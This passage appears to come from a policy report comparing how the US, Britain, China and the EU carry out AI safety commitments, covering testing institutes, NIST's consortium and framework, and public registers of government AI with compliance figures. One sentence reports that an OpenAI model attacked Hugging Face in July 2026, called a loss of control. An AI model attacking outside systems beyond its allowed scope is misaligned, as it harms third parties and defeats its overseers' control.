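Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A published benchmark of hacking skills could guide attackers, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on it. But secrecy does not require one agency to run the whole process. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. It suggests that federally funded research centres with security clearance, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, should check the assessments, and that NIST should publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. These checks would take time but would not reveal the benchmark to the public.

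Officials can also sometimes use trade law to stop a release, although the testing order gives them no such power. On 12 June, ten days after the order, Lutnick told Anthropic that two of its newest models were subject to export controls for every foreign user. Anthropic then switched off access worldwide, according to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026). The Wilson Center describes the control as temporary and says it followed warnings from Anthropic's partners about ways around the safeguards. A company that volunteers its model for testing may worry that a bad result will lead to export controls.

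As of December 2026, the American commitment to test advanced models counts as operationalized, because CAISI has agreements with five developers and has published results that outsiders can check. This does not apply to the June scheme, which cannot yet be verified.

### The consortium and the risk framework

NIST also set up a consortium of companies, universities and other organisations around its testing institute to work on ways to measure AI. In its invitation, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), NIST asked for help with "safe and trustworthy AI systems". The institute sent consortium members a new agreement in March 2025. EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a repost of a WIRED report, says that the agreement dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills expected of members. The agreement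 also no longer mentioned tools for tracing where content came from or for labelling AI-generated material, and it added a request to prioritise "reducing ideological bias".

This was the clearest change in wording in the institute's history, but its practical effect is hard to identify. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* notes that NIST has shared no records of the consortium's meetings, goals or achievements. Outsiders therefore cannot compare what the members did before and after they signed.

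In May 2026 NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium. It had grown from about 200 members to about 280, and NIST said it would now focus on "AI innovation and adoption". Some safety work remains among its six task groups. One deals with chemical and biological security, one with risks and impacts, and one with the bias and limitations of generative tools. However, bias may mean something different here. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST intends one of the groups, apparently the one on bias, to support the use of language models in intelligence analysis. An analyst needs to know whether a model's summaries are slanted, which is a different problem from software that rejects more applicants from one ethnic group.

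Many companies use NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) to organise their safety work. The Action Plan told NIST to cut references to diversity and other topics from the framework. More than a year later, in August 2026, the web version still carried a notice that a revised version was "in progress".

The plan set no deadline, so the revision is not formally late, but the fact that it is still unfinished shows that instructions to weaken a safety document can stall just as promises to strengthen one can. The effect will depend on how NIST interprets the instruction. A narrow edit would mostly change a passage about diversity in the teams that manage AI risk. A broad edit could also remove "fair, with harmful bias managed" from the framework's list of what makes AI trustworthy, which would give companies that follow the framework less reason to test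 for discrimination.

### Britain's institute

The British government's 2021 AI strategy promised only that officials would coordinate assessments of long-term risk, and it did not mention a testing body. After ChatGPT appeared, the government announced a £100 million taskforce in April 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. The strategy probably did not lead to the institute. ChatGPT and the safety summit that Britain hosted that month are more likely causes, although the strategy shows that some officials had taken up long-term risk before the subject became popular.

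Ministers renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, days after the UK and the United States declined to sign the Paris AI summit declaration. Fortune (2025) reported that the institute would no longer focus on social issues such as bias and AI-driven disinformation. In its notice, the government described the excluded issues as "bias or freedom of speech". It also announced a new criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office on problems such as fraud and images of child abuse.

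The institute grew after the change. It had about 30 technical staff in spring 2024 and more than 100 by January 2026, including people who had worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It received £240 million in the 2025 spending review to cover several years. Even spread over four years, the yearly amount would be several times CAISI's annual budget. The institute also funds outside research through grants. In 2025 the government signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, though access to their models is still voluntary.

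The UK AI Security Institute publishes more about American models than CAISI does. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of tests, and its 2026 results name the models. On the expert-level tasks in a 95-task cyber suite, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an average pass rate of 71.4% and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 68.6% (Digital Watch, *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*). In July the institute published its first analysis of how far downloadable models trail the best closed ones at hacking, and found that the gap had shrunk during the year (Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*).

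The excluded topics have not vanished completely. The UK Government now lists a study of AI persuasion, published in the journal *Science*, among the institute's achievements. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked with chatbots about political issues, and the methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. This is very close to research on disinformation. The study is weak evidence about current priorities, because the researchers may have planned it before the institute changed its name, but the institute did publish it.

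The British commitment to study extreme and long-term risk counts as operationalized and is probably the most successful of the three British test cases. Its wording was vague and it had no deadline, but it survived a change of governing party. Early money and technical staff seem to explain its success better than the text of the strategy does. It also needed no new law, unlike the promise to give the institute a statutory basis, which ministers have not kept.

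### Topics that lost and gained support

Comparing the two institutes topic by topic gives a clearer picture than comparing their names.

| Topic | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | "AI fairness" removed from the 2025 partner agreement; a task group on bias since 2026 | Outside the institute's focus |
| Disinformation | NIST told to delete references to misinformation from its risk framework | Outside the institute's focus, despite the persuasion study |
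| Tracing and labelling AI content | Removed from the partner agreement; NIST told to consider a guideline on detecting deepfakes | No stated change |
| Cyberattacks | More support: new tests and a role for the NSA | More support: frequent published tests |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Kept in CAISI's mandate and proposed budget | Kept |
| Loss of control | Not named in CAISI's mandate | Kept, with grants for alignment research |

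The changes can be read as governments abandoning safety or as narrowing it to national security. The first three rows and leaders' statements support the first reading. JD Vance told the Paris summit that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", and Carvao (2025) argues in an opinion article that the American renaming marked a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competition. Other sources support the second reading. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie, writing for an advocacy group, welcomed the change as a continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name". The Congressional Research Service sees an apparent shift from AI safety to AI security, and Fudan University describes American testing as moving from civilian bodies into the military and intelligence system.

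The second reading fits the record better, because a government that had given up on safety is unlikely to have sought to more than double its testers' funding. But it is only partly reassuring, because the people who lost most are those whom ordinary AI systems treat unfairly, and tests for hacking skills do not protect them. In Britain, the loss may partly reflect a division of labour, since the data protection and equality regulators already deal with discrimination. In the US, the budget office weakened a second safeguard in April 2025, a month after the partner agreement changed, by dropping its requirement that federal agencies test for discrimination.

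The two countries differ most on loss of control. The word "demonstrable" in CAISI's mandate could have excluded this risk in 2025, when most of the evidence came from laboratory experiments. Excluding it became harder to justify in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had attacked Hugging Face. Obernolte called this a loss of control and cited it as a reason to give CAISI more money. But the voluntary tests that Trump had ordered in June measure how well models can hack, not whether they will stay inside their test environment.

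### China's association

The China AI Safety and Development Association began in February 2025, at an event alongside the Paris summit. Its founders call it China's version of an AI safety institute. Its main purpose is to represent China in discussions with such institutes abroad, according to *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), which draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents. This role is unusual for China, which normally prefers to discuss AI through the United Nations.

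The body's English name puts safety before development, but its Chinese name reverses the order and calls it a research network, which is a more accurate description. It links universities, state laboratories and research groups under the industry ministry, and its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Its best-known figures include Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, and the computer scientist Andrew Yao. One surprising member is an industry ministry centre with little background in AI safety. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to provide support services or to advocate for development.

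The association has no known power to demand access to a model, set rules for developers or delay a release. Its official status is also unclear. Its leaders credibly say they have the government's support, but the exact relationship is not public. The members that test models, such as CAICT and Shanghai AI Lab, would presumably continue if the association closed. Its value at home is therefore mostly indirect, in giving more standing to experts who worry about catastrophic risks when they advise officials, and several of these experts were already well connected.

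The government chose a network instead of putting one institution in charge, which left China without a single body responsible for testing frontier models. Singer and colleagues thought in June 2025 that the association might eventually help the government build its own capacity for this testing. The association's mandate has not changed yet, and it does not fulfil the Third Plenum's promise of a system for overseeing AI safety.

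## Public registers of AI systems in use

A public register lists AI systems that organisations use or sell, with some details about each. It comes closer than a strategy, rule or standard to showing whether a commitment has been applied to a working system. The United States, Britain and China have registers, and the EU plans one.

| | United States | Britain | China | EU (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
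| Who files | Federal agencies, except Defense and the intelligence agencies | Central departments and some other public bodies | Companies that offer AI services to the public | Providers of high-risk systems, and public bodies that use them |
| Latest count | 3,611 | At least 125 | 5,822 | None yet |
| Public information on safeguards | Short answers about high-impact uses | Descriptions of risks and assessments | None | Summaries of some assessments |

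The totals are not comparable, because the American and British registers cover the government's own AI and the Chinese one covers companies' products.

### American inventories

Trump's 2020 order created the federal inventory, and Congress later required it by law. The earliest inventories had large gaps. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) counted 710 entries for 2023, 2,133 for 2024 and 3,611 for 2025.

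Part of this growth comes from better reporting. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, more than a quarter of the latest increase. It attributed the change mainly to research projects it had not listed before, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the growth at 105% because it starts from a lower 2024 count of 1,757.

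US federal agencies marked 351 AI uses as rights- or safety-impacting in 2024 and 445 as high-impact in 2025, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Veterans Affairs has 215 of the 445. The health department reported the most AI uses of any agency, 447, but marked only two as high-impact.

The inventory asks about safeguards for high-impact uses. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* tallies the answers for all 445.

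| Safeguard | In place | In progress | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | 45 | 82 | 318 |
| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | 317 |
| Independent review | 37 | 90 | 318 |
| Monitoring | 40 | 87 | 318 |
| Training for operators | 45 | 82 | 318 |
| A way to appeal | 16 | 78 | 317 |

Agencies said that an appeal process did not apply to the other 34.

Most of the missing answers could come from uses that were not deployed, which do not have to meet the requirements. The percentages in Das and colleagues' study imply that about 227 of the 445 uses were deployed and 218 were not. Agencies also had until 28 January 2026 to publish their inventories, two months before the safeguards were due, so "in progress" was a legitimate answer. Even so, at most 37 of the 227 deployed uses (16%) had a finished impact assessment, and some of the deployed systems had been running for years.

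### The April 2026 deadline

Agencies had to put the minimum practices in place by 3 April 2026 or stop using the system. FedScoop asked 28 of them what they had done.

| Agency | Position after the deadline |
|---|---|
| Labor | Said it had met every requirement; lists one high-impact use |
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the safeguards for 90 deployed uses; moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them |
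| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but listed monitoring as in progress and had not finished an independent review |
| State | Retired one use; gave no information on appeals for two others |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Downgraded one use; had not met all the requirements for its one deployed high-impact use |
| Energy | Downgraded both of its deployed high-impact uses |
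| Justice, Health, Commerce, Transportation, Homeland Security | No public update and no reply |

Veterans Affairs, which had earlier left the question about potential impacts blank for 94 deployed uses, improved the most. The budget office's combined file did not include the department's new answers in August, so anyone who relies on that file will underestimate compliance.

Agencies rarely used the formal exceptions. FedScoop found one waiver in use, for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that the Energy Department does not class as high-impact. An agency that can reclassify a system has little need for a waiver. Extensions were much more common under Biden's memo. ICTworks' *Critical Analysis of 2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) counts 206 uses with extensions of up to a year, or 59% of the 351 risky uses in the final 2024 file. ICTworks puts non-compliance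 at 91%, apparently because it started from a smaller total, but agencies with approved extensions were still following the rules.

Homeland Security updated its inventory in late July, almost four months after the deadline. The update filled in most of the missing information about safeguards but removed some earlier answers, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity-checking tool for travellers without giving a reason and deleted its earlier answers about safeguards. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved its licence plate reader back to "pilot", although the tool had been operating since September 2025. Small, short pilots are exempt from the minimum practices.

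### Changing categories and missing entries

Das and colleagues linked 1,332 entries across the 2024 and 2025 files, mostly by matching titles and descriptions, because the 2024 file had no identification numbers. Of 272 linked uses that agencies had called rights- or safety-impacting, 44 were no longer classed as high-impact a year later. Agencies moved 16 of these to a new category, "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact", which requires a written reason. They classed the other 28 as "not high-impact", which requires no reason, and gave none for 18 of them.

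The written reasons are often uninformative. The Justice Department used the same sentence for all 32 of its entries in the new category. Two of its offices listed PATTERN, a tool that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, but only one called it high-impact. Some downgrades may well be correct, but a reader cannot tell which.

The 2025 form also dropped the questions on notice, human alternatives and disparities between groups, after the 2025 memo weakened or removed the corresponding duties. Some agencies may still give notice voluntarily, but the inventory no longer shows which ones.

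Uses left out of the inventory entirely are harder to detect than unanswered questions within an entry. ICE began using a translation tool for immigration interviews in June 2025, about a year before the inventory listed it as deployed. Most everyday chatbot use is also missing from the inventory. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies fill in one form to certify that they use common commercial products, and list a product separately only if its use is high-impact. On that form, 37 of 45 agencies named Microsoft Copilot, but the form had no questions about what data staff put into it or who checks the results.

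### One record: the Hurricane Score

In February 2019, ICE began using an algorithm called the Hurricane Score to rate people who lived in the community while their immigration cases continued. Scores ranged from one to five, with higher scores indicating a higher predicted likelihood of absconding. Das and colleagues compared the algorithm's 2024 and 2025 register entries.

| Promised safeguard | What the entries say | Can an outsider verify it? |
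|---|---|---|
| Testing for errors and bias | 2024: error analysis and monitoring deal with false positives and bias. 2025: mentions only false positives | No; the form does not ask for error rates or test reports |
| Care with demographic data | 2024: country of origin is one of the inputs. 2025: it is not listed | Only that the answer changed, not that the model did |
| Human judgement | 2025: the score is "one of many factors" | No; the entry does not show how much weight officers gave it |
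| A way to appeal | 2024: there is an established process. 2025: the law precludes an appeal | Partly; a lawyer could check the law |

The entries show that the tool existed, which agency ran it and what it was for. An outsider mostly has to rely on ICE's own account of the safeguards. The record could still help someone with a high score, because their lawyer could ask which law rules out an appeal and why the department had reported an appeal process a year earlier.

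Homeland Security had retired the tool by July 2026. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that it had not helped as ICE intended. The April deadline could also have been the reason, so the retirement is weak evidence that the safeguards worked.

### Britain's transparency records

In its 2021 AI strategy, the UK government promised a common standard for disclosing algorithms in government, and it published the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard that November. The standard covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact with the public directly. Each record has a short summary and a longer account of how the tool works, its data, its risks and any impact assessments. The government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* allows organisations to leave out information that would, for example, harm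 law enforcement or let people game the system.

Filing was voluntary until February 2024, when the government announced that it would require central departments to file. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) explains that no statute backs the rule, nobody outside the organisation verifies the records, and departments face no penalty for failing to file.

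| Date | Published records |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Fewer than 10 |
| May 2024 | About 6 |
| January 2025 | 33 |
| May 2025 | 59 early in the month |
| April 2026 | 125 |

The requirement had little effect at first. In November 2024 the *Guardian* reported that no Whitehall department had registered a tool since the announcement. The following March, the Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025) criticised slow progress. The committee had found only 33 records, according to LBC's *Out-of-date government IT systems ‘hampering public sector adoption of AI’*. The technology department's most senior official had already told the committee there was "more to do on transparency", according to Computer Weekly's *DSIT permanent secretary says more AI transparency needed* (2025).

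Progress then became much faster. By 8 May 2025, officials had added 53 records in a year, according to Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). The government also gave departments until the end of 2025 to publish a record for every in-scope tool they had identified by March 2025. Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports that they met this deadline. *Designing transparency for government AI* gives a total of 125 records, while Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus* has the highest count, with 136 records from 73 public bodies.

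The target was easier to meet than it sounds. It did not cover arm's-length bodies, which run many public services, or tools that departments adopted after March 2025. It also covered only the tools that departments had identified themselves, so a department that overlooked a tool could still meet the target.

Published records can also go out of date. In 2022 Hampshire and Thames Valley Police registered a tool for assessing the risk of further domestic abuse. Their detailed record lists 46 risk factors but has no impact assessment, which the police said would follow before deployment. Pi and colleagues found that in 2025 the record still had no assessment and did not show that the police had put the project on hold. Police forces file voluntarily, so this case may not be typical of departments, but departments also decide for themselves when a change is large enough to report.

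As of December 2026, the British commitment counts as implemented, because departments must file records and outsiders can read them. This took more than four years from the strategy, and most of the records came after the government set a deadline and a central team began helping departments.

### China's filings

Chinese companies must file before launching a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice means every AI service open to the public. In its filing, a company identifies the person responsible for the algorithm, describes the product and assesses its own security on a form designed for that type of algorithm. Developers of large models must also pass the pre-launch safety assessment and submit their lists of blocked keywords and rules for labelling data.

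By November 2025, China's public lists had 5,822 algorithms from 3,787 organisations, and about 87% of the entries were for generative AI. The lists include many services built on other companies' models, so the total is not a count of approved large models. It may also partly reflect subsidies, because some cities pay companies to register. Shenzhen offers up to 1 million yuan per algorithm.

Filing has more force in China than in Britain or the United States. A company that launches without filing can be fined or have its service taken down, and some app stores ask for a filing number. Companies must report changes within ten working days.

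China's internet regulator publishes only the name and type of each registered algorithm, the company, the product, its purpose and the filing number. It releases these details in batches of Word documents, with no way to search the whole list. The lists can reveal companies before they become well known. DeepSeek first appeared in June 2024, seven months before its best-known model made it famous. But outsiders can confirm only that a chatbot has a filing number, not how it scored on the tests for discrimination or forbidden content.

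The regulator lists only approved filings, so outsiders cannot count refusals. Pi and colleagues could not establish how officials verify what companies submit, or whether they have enough staff to do so. The filings are good evidence that China's rules reach products on the market, but they do little to show that the safeguards in those products work.

### The EU database

The AI Act requires a public EU database of high-risk systems in sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit. Providers will have to register these systems before selling them, and public authorities will have to register the ones they use. The authorities' entries should include summaries of their assessments of the effects on fundamental rights. Outsiders would learn more from these summaries than from the yes-or-no answers in the American inventory. Entries on policing, migration and border control will go into a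 non-public section.

Companies do not have to register these uses until the postponed high-risk duties begin on 2 December 2027 (RiskTemplate, 2026). A private company's recruitment tool that goes on sale before then may never appear in the database, because older products are exempt.
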